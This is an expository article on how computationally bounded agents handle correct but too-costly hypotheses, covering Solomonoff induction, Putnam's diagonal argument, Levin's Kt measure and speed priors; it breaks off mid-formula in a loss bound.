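# Computationally Bounded Agents and Hypotheses Too Costly to Compute

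## Correct hypotheses and usable hypotheses

A computationally bounded agent is a reasoner, human or mechanical, that can carry out only a limited number of calculation steps before it must answer. Such an agent can hold a theory that is right in every detail and still be unable to calculate a prediction from it in the time available. The theory is then correct but not usable. Most theories of induction, the reasoning that leads from past observations to expectations about new ones, ignore this limit and assume that an agent who holds a theory also knows everything it implies, which actual reasoners do not. Philosophers, logicians and computer scientists disagree about what a bounded agent should do with a correct theory it cannot use.

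### Hypotheses, predictors and losses

A hypothesis is a rule, usually taken to be a program, that assigns probabilities to possible observations. "This coin lands heads with probability 3/4, regardless of earlier flips" is a hypothesis, and so is a simulation of the planets' orbits. A hypothesis is correct when its probabilities match the process that produces the observations. It mathematically determines those probabilities even if nobody calculates them. A predictor is a procedure that takes the observations so far and computes probabilities for the next one. The agent's budget is the number of computing steps it may use for a prediction.

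Predictions are usually scored by log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the actual outcome. The loss is 1 bit if that probability was 1/2, 2 bits if it was 1/4, zero if it was 1, and infinite if it was 0, as when the predictor was certain of a different outcome. Losses add up over a sequence, and the total equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the whole sequence.

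Log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) defines such a rule as one under which a forecaster who thinks an event has chance y gets the best expected score by reporting y. No predictor can therefore expect to beat the probabilities of a correct hypothesis. Suppose the coin's true chance of heads is 0.75. A predictor that gives heads 0.75 loses about 0.811 bits per toss on average, one that gives heads 0.7 loses about 0.820, and one that treats the coin as fair loses exactly 1. The regret of one predictor against another is its extra total loss on the same observations. Over a thousand tosses, the expected regret against the correct predictor is about 9 bits for the 0.7 predictor and about 189 for the fair-coin predictor, so the 0.7 hypothesis is well worth having even though it is wrong.

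An agent that does not know which hypothesis is correct can weigh several. It starts with a prior probability P(h) for each hypothesis h and, on seeing evidence e, revises it by Bayes' rule:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) · P(h) / P(e)

Here P(e | h) is the probability that h assigns to the evidence, and P(e) is the average of those probabilities over all the hypotheses, weighted by their priors. Suppose the agent gives equal priors to the fair coin and the three-in-four coin, and then sees three heads in a row. The fair coin gives that run probability 1/8 and the three-in-four coin gives it 27/64, so the probability of the three-in-four coin rises from 1/2 to 27/35, or about 0.77. For the next toss, the agent averages the two hypotheses by their new weights and gives heads a probability of about 0.69. A predictor that works this way is called a Bayesian mixture.

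*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, derives a bound on how much worse a mixture can predict than any hypothesis h in it. The mixture gives any sequence e at least the probability P(h) · P(e | h), because that product is one term of the average. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total loss exceeds that of h by at most −log₂ P(h) bits. If h has a prior of 1/1024, this excess loss, called regret, never passes 10 bits, however many observations the agent sees. The bound holds even when realizability fails, that is, when the true process is not among the hypotheses the agent considers. In that case, however, the agent's probabilities may swing back and forth forever, and its estimates of hidden quantities may be bad.

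### Logical omniscience

All of this uses P(e | h), which takes only two multiplications to compute in the coin example. But if the hypothesis is a program that runs for a century before it yields a probability, computing P(e | h) takes a century. LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty*, an encyclopedia entry on a discussion site, explains that evaluating the probability of the evidence given a hypothesis requires knowing what the hypothesis implies. Anyone who applies Bayes' rule as written assumes logical omniscience, which means that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes.

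Philosophers met the same assumption in the theory of knowledge. According to *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), formal accounts of knowledge begin with harmless axioms, such as that someone who knows P and knows Q also knows "P and Q". They then assume that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, so an agent who learns the rules of chess thereby knows whether White can force a win. One way to avoid this is to represent the agent's knowledge as a list of sentences that need not include their own consequences. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, which compares four approaches to the problem, describes such a representation. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* dismisses the list because it doesn't help explain how or why the agent knows what is on it.

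The assumption can also lead to bad bargains. Savage, one of the founders of the theory of personal probability, worried that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize. He wondered whether the theory could account for the effort of thinking, or whether trying to do so would lead to paradox. Ian Hacking, who took up the puzzle, thought it was entirely general.

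The person in Savage's case lacks a calculation. MacFie separates this kind of uncertainty from the more familiar kind, in which facts about the world are missing. Nobody has yet observed whether it will rain tomorrow, whereas the definition of π already settles its digits. *Embedded Agency* points out that an agent could know the true physics and initial conditions of its universe and still be able to infer their consequences only very roughly. The agent would hold the correct hypothesis about everything, but it could not even test that hypothesis in the Bayesian way, because an agent that does not know what a hypothesis implies cannot tell how much an observation supports it.

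### Three ways to be out of reach

A correct hypothesis can be unusable because the agent cannot find it, cannot score it against past data, or cannot compute its prediction before the outcome arrives. All three problems can occur with a single stream of bits.

A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short secret seed into a long string that no fast test can tell from coin flips. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition, in which "fast" means polynomial time, so the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the seed's length k. A fast test may distinguish the generator's output from true coin flips only by a margin that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in k. Equivalently, no fast predictor that sees the string so far can guess the next bit with more than a negligible edge over one half. Nobody has proved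 that such generators exist. They depend on the existence of one-way functions, which are quick to compute but infeasible to invert, and modern cryptography depends on the same conjecture. Even so, people use programs every day that they trust to behave this way. The numerical library Jax, for example, makes its random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key.

Suppose an agent watches a stream from a generator with a 128-bit seed, at one bit per second. The definition concerns what happens as seeds get longer, so we must also assume that at this fixed length no test within the agent's budget does noticeably better than chance. If the agent has the seed and a machine that runs the generator faster than the stream, it predicts every bit with certainty and incurs no loss.

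If the agent is not given the seed, the correct hypothesis is still short, at 128 bits more than the generator's code, but the agent has no feasible way to find it. There are 2¹²⁸ possible seeds, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a machine that tried a trillion every second would need around 10¹⁹ years to try them all. The obstacle is computation rather than data. Each new bit rules out about half of the remaining wrong seeds, so after about 150 bits only the right one probably remains. An agent with unlimited computation and equal priors on all the seeds would lose at most 128 bits in total, by the guarantee for mixtures. An agent that always answers "one half" loses 1 bit per second, and no fast agent does noticeably better. After a million bits, which take a little under twelve days, the regret of the one-half agent against the unlimited one is at least 999,872 bits.

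The theory of learning from examples contains the same gap between having enough data and being able to use it. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* presents a theorem of Leslie Valiant's about a learner who must pick a hypothesis from a finite class H that contains the true one. The learner sees m examples, each an independent draw from the same source as the future cases. If

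m = (1/ε) · ln(|H| / δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in the class that fits all m examples will also be right on at least a share 1 − ε of future cases. With 2¹²⁸ hypotheses, an error rate of one in a hundred and a failure probability of one in a thousand, about 9,600 examples are enough. But the theorem provides no method for finding a hypothesis that fits. Let the class consist of pseudorandom functions, one for each seed, which look to any fast test like tables of coin flips. A fast learner that could predict new values of such a function would thereby tell it apart from a random one, and so contradict the assumption. Nor does the difficulty arise only with functions that somebody designed to be hard. For some quite natural tasks, such as inferring the rules of a certain kind of grammar from examples of good and bad sentences, a fast method of finding a rule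 that fits would also break widely used ciphers.

The agent without the seed might fall back on a vaguer hypothesis that is easy to find, namely that somebody drew a seed at random and fed it to this generator. This hypothesis is also correct if the seed was drawn at random. The agent can even generate a sample stream from it by drawing a seed of its own. But it cannot compute the probability that the hypothesis assigns to the stream it has actually seen. That probability is the share of the 2¹²⁸ seeds that yield the stream, and no fast method can compute this share in general. Such a method would distinguish the generator's output from coin flips. There are 2²⁵⁶ strings of 256 bits, and the generator can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of them, so a string of true coin flips would almost surely have probability zero under the hypothesis, while the generator's own output never would. The agent therefore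 lacks the P(e | h) it needs for Bayes' rule, even though the hypothesis takes only one sentence to state. Finzi and colleagues treat sampling and evaluating probabilities as separate requirements when they define a time-bounded probabilistic model. Within the allotted steps, the program must be able to evaluate the probability of any given string, and it must be able to draw samples.

Finally, suppose that the agent has the seed again but the generator is slower. Each bit takes ten seconds to compute, each computation starts from the result of the previous one, and there is no shortcut. An hour into the stream, 3,600 bits have arrived and the agent has computed 360. If all 360 match, the agent can be almost certain of its hypothesis, since coin flips would have done as well with probability 2⁻³⁶⁰. But it has not predicted any bits, because it finishes computing each one only after that bit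 has arrived, and it keeps falling further behind. With a head start of a little over nine hours, it would have every bit of the first hour ready in time. If the generator worked like the one in Jax, which can compute any number in the series without the earlier ones, the agent could skip ahead and predict about one bit in ten.

### A working definition of usability

A hypothesis is usable for an agent if the agent can derive predictions from it, within its budget and before learning the outcome, that have a lower expected log loss than the predictions it would otherwise make. Whether a hypothesis is usable therefore depends on the budget, the question and the deadline. The slow generator showed how much the deadline can matter.

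MacFie concentrates on a simple way to handle limited computing resources. It sets a bound on those resources, counts as feasible only the functions an agent can compute within that bound, and looks for the best-scoring one. As more computing power becomes available, more functions become feasible, and a hypothesis that was useless last year may become usable even though the evidence for it hasn't changed.

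Whether a hypothesis is usable also depends, less obviously, on the question. A person who is asked whether 43 × 37 = 1591 can confirm it quickly, since (40 + 3)(40 − 3) = 1600 − 9, but may be stuck when asked for the prime factors of 1591, although the two answers have the same content. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* explains this example, which is Robert Stalnaker's, by treating each question as a member of an infinite family. A person can have a fast method for multiplying numbers without having one for factoring them. Similarly, the agent with the missing seed cannot find the seed but can check a candidate it is given in moments.

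Another reason usability has to concern families of questions is that, as MacFie observes, the best possible output for a single question is the true answer, and some very short program has that answer written into it. But the same question can belong to both a hard family and an easy one. "Is 432,150 composite?" is hard as a case of "is this large number composite?" and trivial as a case of "is this large number ending in 0 composite?", so a person's success depends on noticing the last digit. Partly for such reasons, *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* does not claim that complexity theory has come close to solving the problem of logical omniscience.

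Six views compete over how an agent should treat the hypotheses it cannot run:

- Every computable hypothesis counts, whatever it costs to run, and the ideal predictor is a mixture of them all that practical predictors can only approximate.
- Slow hypotheses should get less weight, so that a program's running time lowers its prior probability just as its length does.
- Usefulness is relative to the observer's budget, and a string with a short exact description can be plain noise to an observer who cannot afford to recover it.
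- An agent can be uncertain about what its own hypotheses imply, and can hold probabilities for the results of calculations it has not finished.
- A hypothesis need only describe part of the world, which lets an agent use a regularity it can afford to compute and leave the rest open.
- The whole program should be judged, not its hypotheses, by how well it performs on the machine that has to run it.

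## The view that every computable hypothesis counts, whatever it costs to run

In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a method of prediction, now known as Solomonoff induction, that uses a Bayesian mixture over all computable hypotheses. A program that runs for a century before it yields a probability gets the same prior weight as a program of equal length that yields one immediately. Defenders of the method hold that it sets the standard for the predictors people can run, though they do not expect anyone to run the method itself.

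### The case for the universal mixture

A predictor with no prior leanings learns nothing. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, illustrate this with functions that map each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. Suppose an agent has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict where 0 goes. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and they divide evenly among the 19 possible answers. An agent that gave every function the same prior therefore still gives each answer a probability of 1/19, as it did at the start. To expect 0 to go to 0, an agent must have favoured, before seeing any data, the function that leaves every number unchanged. Earlier problems cannot justify that preference from scratch, because learning which functions tend to turn up is a problem of the same kind. Results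 like this are called No Free Lunch theorems.

Solomonoff's choice was to favour short programs and exclude none. Let μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on be all the computable hypotheses about a stream of bits, each of which assigns a probability μᵢ(x) to every finite string x. Give each a positive weight w(i) so that the weights add up to at most 1. The mixture is

ξ(x) = w(1)·μ₁(x) + w(2)·μ₂(x) + w(3)·μ₃(x) + …

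and its probability that the next bit is 1, after the string x, is ξ(x1)/ξ(x). The usual weight is about 2^(−K), where K is the hypothesis's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program for it. The sum takes in programs of every sort, even ones that simulate whole worlds with reasoning agents in them, which causes difficulties of its own.

The regret guarantee for small mixtures carries over to this infinite one by the same reasoning. For any i we choose, ξ(x) is at least w(i)·μᵢ(x), so

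loss of ξ − loss of μᵢ = log₂(μᵢ(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ −log₂ w(i).

If a hypothesis has weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the mixture loses at most 100 bits more than that hypothesis does over the whole sequence. The derivation does not use the hypothesis's running time. If the code for the pseudorandom generator with a 128-bit seed takes 1,000 bits, the mixture loses at most about 1,128 bits on the entire stream, even if the generator takes a year to compute each bit.

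The guarantee also limits how far the mixture's probabilities can be from the true ones. If the data come from μᵢ, the expected squared differences between the two add up to at most ln 2 times the bound in bits, by an inequality used in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026). For a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the total is at most about 69. A prediction of a single bit that is off by 0.1 adds 0.02 to the total (0.01 for each outcome), so the expected number of predictions that are off by 0.1 or more is below 3,500, even over an infinite sequence.

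*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) distinguishes two readings of the mixture, only one of which assumes a computable world. On the first, the μᵢ are hypotheses about nature. The mixture then converges on the truth if nature follows one of them, but it is hard to judge whether nature does. On the second, each μᵢ is a rival predictor. The regret bound holds for every string, so the mixture does nearly as well as any computable rival, even on data that no program could generate. This reading requires only the methods of prediction to be computable, which is a natural thing to require of methods. The argument resembles the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's attempt to justify induction by showing that it succeeds wherever success is possible.

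Ebtekar and colleagues extend this by letting the weights depend on all the information the agent already has, which they call its "information vantage point". They measure program length relative to that information. Someone who has memorised *Hamlet* can specify the whole play with the words "text of Hamlet", while somebody else might need the full text. They prove that, with lengths measured this way, no predictor can beat the mixture by more than the information about the data that the predictor already contained. A rival can win only if it had part of the answer in advance, for example if its code included next year's sports results.

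### Putnam's diagonal argument

The universal mixture is not itself computable. The reason goes back to an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's programme of inductive logic. Putnam asked two things of a universal method: that it eventually detect every computable pattern, and that one be able to compute its predictions. No method meets both demands. The proof, in the short form that Sterkenburg gives, builds a sequence against any computable predictor p:

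1. Compute the probabilities that p gives to the first bit. At least one of the two values gets 1/2 or less. Make that value the first bit, choosing 0 if there is a tie.
2. Show p that bit, compute its probabilities for the second bit, and again choose a value that gets 1/2 or less. Continue in this way forever.
3. The resulting sequence is computable, because the first two steps describe a program that generates it, with p as a subroutine.
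4. Since p gave each bit a probability of at most 1/2, it loses at least 1 bit per symbol, and its predictions never converge on the sequence.
5. The generating program, used as a predictor, loses nothing. The regret of p against it therefore grows without limit.

The sequence built against a predictor can be simple. For example, after n bits containing k ones, the rule of succession gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the next bit is 1. This probability starts at 1/2, so the first bit is 0. It then falls to 1/3, so the second bit is 1. It returns to 1/2, so the third bit is 0. Continuing this way produces the alternating sequence 010101…. The rule counts ones but ignores their order, so it never does better than chance on this sequence.

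Now suppose that ξ were computable. The construction would yield a computable sequence on which ξ's loss is at least t bits after t symbols. But the program for this sequence has some positive weight w in the mixture, so ξ's loss on it can never exceed −log₂ w bits. These bounds contradict each other once t exceeds −log₂ w, so ξ is not computable. The obstacle already arises in listing all and only the computable hypotheses. To do that, a program would have to determine which other programs always output a probability and which run forever, and no program can do this in general.

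The argument also applies under a fixed limit on computing time. Choosing the less likely bit takes one comparison on top of running p, so a predictor that needs a second per bit fails on a sequence that takes barely more than a second per bit to generate. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006), Shane Legg makes the related point that the construction still works if the measure of complexity includes computing time, because flipping a bit takes little computation.

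### Programs that may never answer

Leonid Levin made Solomonoff's theory rigorous around 1970 by allowing programs that may stop producing output. A program can then easily list all the allowed programs, because it doesn't have to check which of them work. The theory uses a universal machine that takes coin flips as its program and writes bits that it can never erase. Let M(x) be the probability that the machine's output begins with x. Each program p that makes the machine print x adds 2^(−length of p) to M(x), counting only programs with no unnecessary bits at the end.

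Some programs print x and then hang, so M(x0) and M(x1) can add up to less than M(x), which makes M a semi-measure. M is also semi-computable, which means that a program can approach it from below. The program runs all candidates in parallel and adds each one's contribution once it prints x. Its estimate never falls and tends to M(x), though nobody can tell how much is still missing. With these weaker requirements, the class of semi-computable semi-measures contains its own universal mixture, M. M dominates every member of the class, meaning that for each member, M gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the member gives it. By using this wider class, Levin avoided the diagonal argument that applies to measures.

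Prediction, however, requires the ratio M(x1)/M(x), which is the probability that the next bit is 1. As more programs are found, the estimates of M(x1) and M(x) never fall, but the estimate of their ratio can move either way. Suppose the first program found to print x is 7 bits long and continues with 1. The estimated ratio is then 1. Next comes a 6-bit program that prints x and continues with 0, which lowers the estimate to 1/3. A 5-bit program that prints x and continues with 1 then raises it to 5/7.

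Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, were the first to prove that the predictor is not even semi-computable. Sterkenburg has a simpler proof. Suppose a program could approach the predictor's probabilities from below. We write ones until the program's estimate for another one passes 1/2, which must happen eventually because the sequence of all ones is computable and the predictor converges on it. The estimate can only rise, so the true probability is also above 1/2. We then write a zero, go back to writing ones until the estimate passes 1/2 again, and repeat this forever. The resulting sequence is computable and has infinitely many zeros, and at each of them the predictor gave a one a probability above 1/2. This contradicts the predictor's convergence on every computable sequence.

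The predictor is only limit-computable, meaning that some program produces a series of answers that converge on the right probability, but one cannot tell how close the latest answer is. Leike and Hutter compare such a program to an anytime algorithm, which a user can stop at any moment for a preliminary answer. They regard limit-computability as the least one should require of an ideal, since an ordinary machine could not even approach anything beyond it. For certain universal machines, the universal mixture fails this requirement if one removes the contributions of the programs that eventually hang.

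Convergence in the limit is little help to someone who must predict now. An hour of computing may give a probability of 0.9 and a second hour 0.2, with nothing to show which is nearer the truth. Sterkenburg points out that the user needs a rule for when to stop. If a program can carry out the rule, the rule and the approximation together form a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction defeats it. If no program can carry out the rule, the user cannot run the predictor. More powerful imaginary machines do not help either, because the diagonal arguments recur at every level.

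One can still build a computable mixture by restricting it to programs up to a certain length and stopping each after a fixed number of steps. The regret bound then holds against programs that finish in time, but not against slower ones, which this view also counts as hypotheses. (Priors that penalise running time exclude slow programs more gradually.) Even with these limits, about 2.5 × 10³⁰ strings of up to 100 bits might be programs, and a machine that processed a trillion every second would take about eighty billion years to make a single prediction. The regret bound of 100 bits covers prediction losses but not computing time.

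### Powerful predictors must be complex

Solomonoff's predictor is not computable, and Legg proved that no computable theory is both nearly as general and just as elegant. He considers predictors that output a definite guess for the next bit, with unlimited data and computing time, and says that a predictor can learn a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. Suppose that a computable predictor p can learn every sequence generated by some program of at most n bits. There is a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of p's prediction. Since p gets every bit wrong, it cannot learn this sequence, so the sequence's shortest program must have more than n bits. But a program consisting of p and a fixed instruction to flip each prediction generates the sequence, and it is only slightly longer than p. So p must be at least n bits long, up to a constant.

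Predictors of nearly that length exist. Such a predictor uses the extra bits to store h, the number of programs of at most n bits that go on producing output forever. At each turn it runs all programs of at most n bits until h of them have produced enough symbols, then copies the next symbol from one that matches the data so far. No general method can compute h, and without it the predictor could not determine when to stop waiting for slow programs.

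The sequences that require complex predictors also take extremely long to compute. Legg shows that one fixed, short predictor learns every sequence for which some program computes the nth symbol in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large n. That covers any sequence a person could hope to generate. But after 50 symbols, this predictor runs every program of up to 50 bits for 2⁵¹ steps each, around 5 × 10³⁰ steps altogether. For sequences with ordinary computation times, the obstacle to prediction is therefore the predictor's running time, which Legg's complexity theorem doesn't limit, rather than the complexity the theorem requires.

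Legg also shows that, for n above some threshold, probably around 1,000, a given formal system cannot prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n. Otherwise a short program could search through all proofs, find such a predictor and print it. That program would need only about log n bits beyond a constant, but the predictor it printed must have a complexity of about n. Legg infers that work on very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental.

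### Approximations that need not agree

Program length depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for "ten zeros and then ones forever", that sequence may have a shorter program than an endless run of zeros, and the corresponding mixture will predict a one after the tenth zero. The standard reply is that any universal language can run programs written in another with a translator of fixed length, so each universal mixture dominates all the others, and their predictions converge with probability one on data from a computable process. Critics also object that nobody can compute the mixture, and the standard reply is to use a computable approximation.

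Sterkenburg reports that the philosopher Sven Neth argued in 2023 that defenders face a dilemma, because they cannot give both replies. The ideal mixtures' convergence depends on each of them giving positive probability to every computable sequence. Putnam's construction shows that any computable approximation gives probability zero to at least one such sequence, and different approximations can do so for different sequences. Suppose one predictor treats every bit as a coin flip, and another gives half its weight to coin flips and half to the sequence of all zeros. After ten zeros, the second gives a further zero a probability of 0.9995, while the first still gives it one half and always will. Either may count as an approximation to Solomonoff induction because, as Sterkenburg observes, any computable predictor is such an approximation under some choice of universal machine and limits on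 length and time.

A defender could accept only approximations that give zero probability to the same sequences, but these would all rule out the same computable patterns before seeing any data, which a universal method was supposed to avoid. Or a defender could say that the incomputable mixture gives the agent's real probabilities and the approximation only estimates them. But it is unclear what could make it true that a physical agent has an incomputable prior if everything the agent does fits a computable one. The dilemma is less of a problem for Ebtekar and colleagues, who let the agent's existing information determine the choice of language and so do not need the differences to disappear with more data. They still have to say which computable approximation the agent should use.

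### Whether an ideal can guide without being run

Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that his theory could serve as a "gold standard" for induction. Philosophers defend ideals of rationality in a similar way, arguing that although no one has perfectly coherent beliefs, people can aim at coherence and get closer to it. For Solomonoff's theory, getting closer has a definite meaning, because one recovers the universal mixture by letting the limits on program length and running time grow without end. Ebtekar and colleagues also cite the record of machine learning, where methods with few built-in assumptions have overtaken methods that relied on human insight. In image recognition, for example, neural networks with a little built-in structure displaced hand-designed features, and networks with even less structure have since largely displaced the earlier networks.

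Sterkenburg objects that if any computable predictor counts as an approximation under some choice of machine and limits, then saying that a field is approaching the ideal is uninformative. He also thinks the ideal is very weak as advice, because it provides no basis for choosing which of the infinitely many universal mixtures to approximate, or for judging which approximations are better in the short term. For example, an agent whose computing budget grows eightfold could run the same programs eight times as long, or it could admit programs up to three bits longer. Both are steps towards the ideal, which provides no reason to prefer either. At every finite stage, the approximation also lacks universal reliability, the one property that made the ideal attractive.

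He also doubts that the theory supports Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. The regret bound can be derived for any positive weights, whether or not they favour short programs. In his view, only the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible remains. He thinks researchers would do better to ask what assumptions their methods build in and where those assumptions hold.

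This criticism seems right about how to allocate limited computation, which the regret bound does not address. But the ideal can still help diagnose why an agent does badly. In the case of the missing seed, comparing the agent with an unlimited reasoner showed that its losses came from a lack of computation. Comparing it only with predictors that fit within its compute limit would not have revealed a problem.

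### Networks trained on random programs

Some researchers have tried to approximate the ideal by training neural networks. According to Li and Teng, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) ran random programs with limits on length and running time, and trained networks to predict the output. A network that reached the lowest possible average log loss would make the same predictions as the Bayesian mixture over the programs that produced its training data. The heavy computation happens once, during training, and each later prediction requires comparatively little. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) develops a similar approach with a different kind of universal machine.

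Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to language models in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*. They argue that a network trained to predict the next symbol across many diverse tasks implicitly learns to approximate Bayesian inference about which task it faces. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that the training in the experiments with random programs is ordinary optimisation, and that the algorithmic structure comes from the process that generates the data.

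Real training never reaches the lowest possible loss, and Li and Teng calculate how much this can increase the network's error. In their preprint, which appeared this month, they report using AI tools to develop and draft the proofs, then checking them. Let η be the network's extra expected loss in bits, compared with the exact mixture, on sequences drawn from the training distribution. For a hypothesis of weight w, the network's total squared error can exceed the mixture's by an amount proportional to η/w. If η is 0.01 and w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, η/w is about 10²⁸, while the exact mixture's total error is at most 69.

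The proof starts with an opening string that the hypothesis in question always produces but to which the mixture assigns a very small probability, q. The proof then changes the predictor to give 0 and 1 equal probability for each of the N bits after this opening. Because the opening occurs in training with probability only q, the change adds at most q·N bits to the expected training loss, so N can be as large as η/q. If the hypothesis is true, the opening is certain to occur and all N bad predictions follow.

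However, the extra squared error, averaged over hypotheses by their training weights, is at most ln 2 times η, or about 0.007 in this example. So a network can do very well on average and still fail badly on a rare hypothesis. Li and Teng also bound the error when the trainer deliberately includes a neglected family of hypotheses. If that family makes up one hundredth of the training data and η is still 0.01, the network's average total squared error on it is at most about 9 more than that of an exact mixture over the family alone. The trainer has to decide in advance which hypotheses matter to get this protection.

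## The view that slow hypotheses should get less weight

Solomonoff's mixture weights a program by its length alone, so it gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. Jürgen Schmidhuber objected to this in *The Speed Prior* (2002) and proposed a prior that gives programs less weight the longer they run. Every program that eventually prints the data keeps some weight, but slow programs get so little that the sum of the weights becomes computable. A cruder method sets a limit on running time and drops every program that exceeds it.

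### Length and time in one measure

Leonid Levin combined length and running time in a measure called Kt. For a string x,

Kt(x) = the minimum of |p| + log₂ t(p, x) over all programs p that print x,

where |p| is the program's length in bits and t(p, x) is the number of steps it takes to print x. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit to the program. If a 100-bit program prints a string in 2²⁰ steps, the string's Kt is at most 120.

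This exchange rate comes from a search procedure. Schmidhuber calls his version FAST in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*. It runs in phases, and in phase i each program p of up to i bits gets 2^(i − |p|) steps, where |p| is its length in bits. In phase 10, for example, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 10-bit program gets one. There are at most 2ᴸ programs of L bits, so the programs of any one length get at most 2ⁱ steps in total during phase i. The next phase restarts these programs and gives each twice as many steps.

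A program p finishes printing x by phase i exactly when |p| + log₂ t(p, x) is at most i. So x first appears in phase Kt(x), rounded up, and anyone can compute Kt(x) by running FAST until x appears and then finding the smallest value of |p| + log₂ t(p, x) among the programs that printed it. The search always ends, because some program contains x and prints it. Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed this way, because a shorter program that prints x might still be running. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, so Kt(x) is roughly the logarithm of the time a systematic search needs to produce x, including the time to find the program as well as run it.

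### Two speed priors

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, turn this measure directly into a prior:

S_Kt(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x) over all programs p that print x.

Each program thus has weight 2^−(length + log₂ time). Without the division by t(p, x), this would be Solomonoff's mixture.

Suppose two programs reproduce the data so far but predict different next bits. One is 50 bits long and needs 2⁶⁰ steps, which gives it weight 2⁻¹¹⁰. The other is 90 bits long and needs 2¹⁰ steps, which gives it weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The fast program gets 1,024 times as much weight as the slow one, although on length alone the slow one would get 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) times as much as the fast one. If these were the only two candidates, the predictor would give the fast program's bit a probability of about 0.999. If that bit turned out wrong, the predictor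 would incur a log loss of about 10 bits, discard the fast program and use the slow one from then on.

Schmidhuber's original prior, which Filan and colleagues write as S_Fast, ranks these two programs the other way round. He started from a postulate that the total prior probability of all strings that cannot be computed within t steps should be inversely proportional to t. To meet it, he gave phase i of FAST the weight 2⁻ⁱ, and within each phase gave every program that prints x the weight 2^(−|p|). One can draw samples from this prior as follows:

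1. Toss a coin until it lands heads, and let i be the number of tosses. The time limit is 2ⁱ steps.
2. Run a universal machine. Whenever it asks for a program bit, toss the coin to choose the bit and halve the time limit.
3. Stop when the machine has used up the limit.

For the output to begin with x, the coin flips must spell out a program p for x, which has probability 2^(−|p|). The initial time limit must also be large enough to leave t steps after |p| halvings, which has a probability of about 2^(−|p|)/t. Multiplying the two gives about 2^(−2|p|)/t, so length counts twice. The 50-bit program then gets about 2⁻¹⁶⁰ and the 90-bit program about 2⁻¹⁹⁰, so the slow 50-bit program gets about a billion times more weight. Priors called "speed priors" can therefore differ sharply in how much they favor fast programs.

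Filan and colleagues show that S_Kt keeps two properties that made Schmidhuber's prior a speed prior. First, the strings that no program can print within t steps have a total probability of at most 1/t, because S_Kt divides the weight of each program for them by more than t, and the undivided weights add up to at most 1. Second, as the data grow, programs that are slower by an ever-growing factor contribute a vanishing share of the total. This happens because t(p, x) is the time to print the whole string so far, so a program's weight keeps falling as the string gets longer. If one program prints n symbols in n steps and another needs n² steps, the slower one has lost about 20 bits more weight than the faster one after a million symbols.

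### How well the speed priors predict

The regret argument for mixtures also applies here. Since S_Kt(x) is at least 2^(−|p|)/t(p, x) for any program p that prints x, the predictor's total log loss on x is at most |p| + log₂ t(p, x) bits.

The pseudorandom generator's code and seed together fill 1,128 bits. If it takes a microsecond per bit on a machine that carries out a billion steps per second, a million bits take about 2³⁰ steps, and the predictor loses at most about 1,158 bits on them. If it takes a year per bit, it is some thirty trillion times slower, but the limit rises by only about 45 bits, to about 1,203, because it grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

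The same bound limits the number of wrong guesses. If the predictor always guesses the more probable bit, it is wrong only when it gave the correct bit a probability of at most one half, so each error adds at least one bit to its total loss. Suppose a 100-bit program generates the first n symbols of a sequence in n² steps. The predictor makes at most 139 errors in the first million symbols and at most 179 in the first trillion, while Solomonoff's predictor would make at most 100 however long the sequence. For any sequence that a program generates in polynomial time, the number of errors under S_Kt grows at most in proportion to log n.

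The programs in the sum are deterministic, so a probabilistic hypothesis enters as a program that turns input bits into outputs with the right frequencies. For a coin with a 3/4 chance of heads, the program can read the input as a binary fraction and print heads if the fraction is below 0.75. An input that starts with 0 or 10 then gives heads, and one that starts with 11 gives tails. In general, a string to which the hypothesis assigns probability 2⁻ᵐ uses about m bits of input. If the hypothesis's probabilities are quick to compute, this conversion is quick too, and S_Kt assigns each string at least the hypothesis's probability divided by a polynomial in the string's length.

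From this, Filan and colleagues derived the first loss bound for a speed prior that covers chance processes in general. Earlier guarantees assumed that the data came from a speed prior or something close to it. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, for instance, argued that one can still predict well when the data come from a different prior, as long as the speed prior dominates it. The 2016 bound covers every process whose probabilities some program can estimate, to within a constant factor, in polynomial time. It applies to any measure of loss that lies between 0 and 1 per prediction. If a predictor that knows the true probabilities has an expected loss of L over n predictions, the excess loss of the S_Kt predictor is at most

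2D + 2√(L·D),

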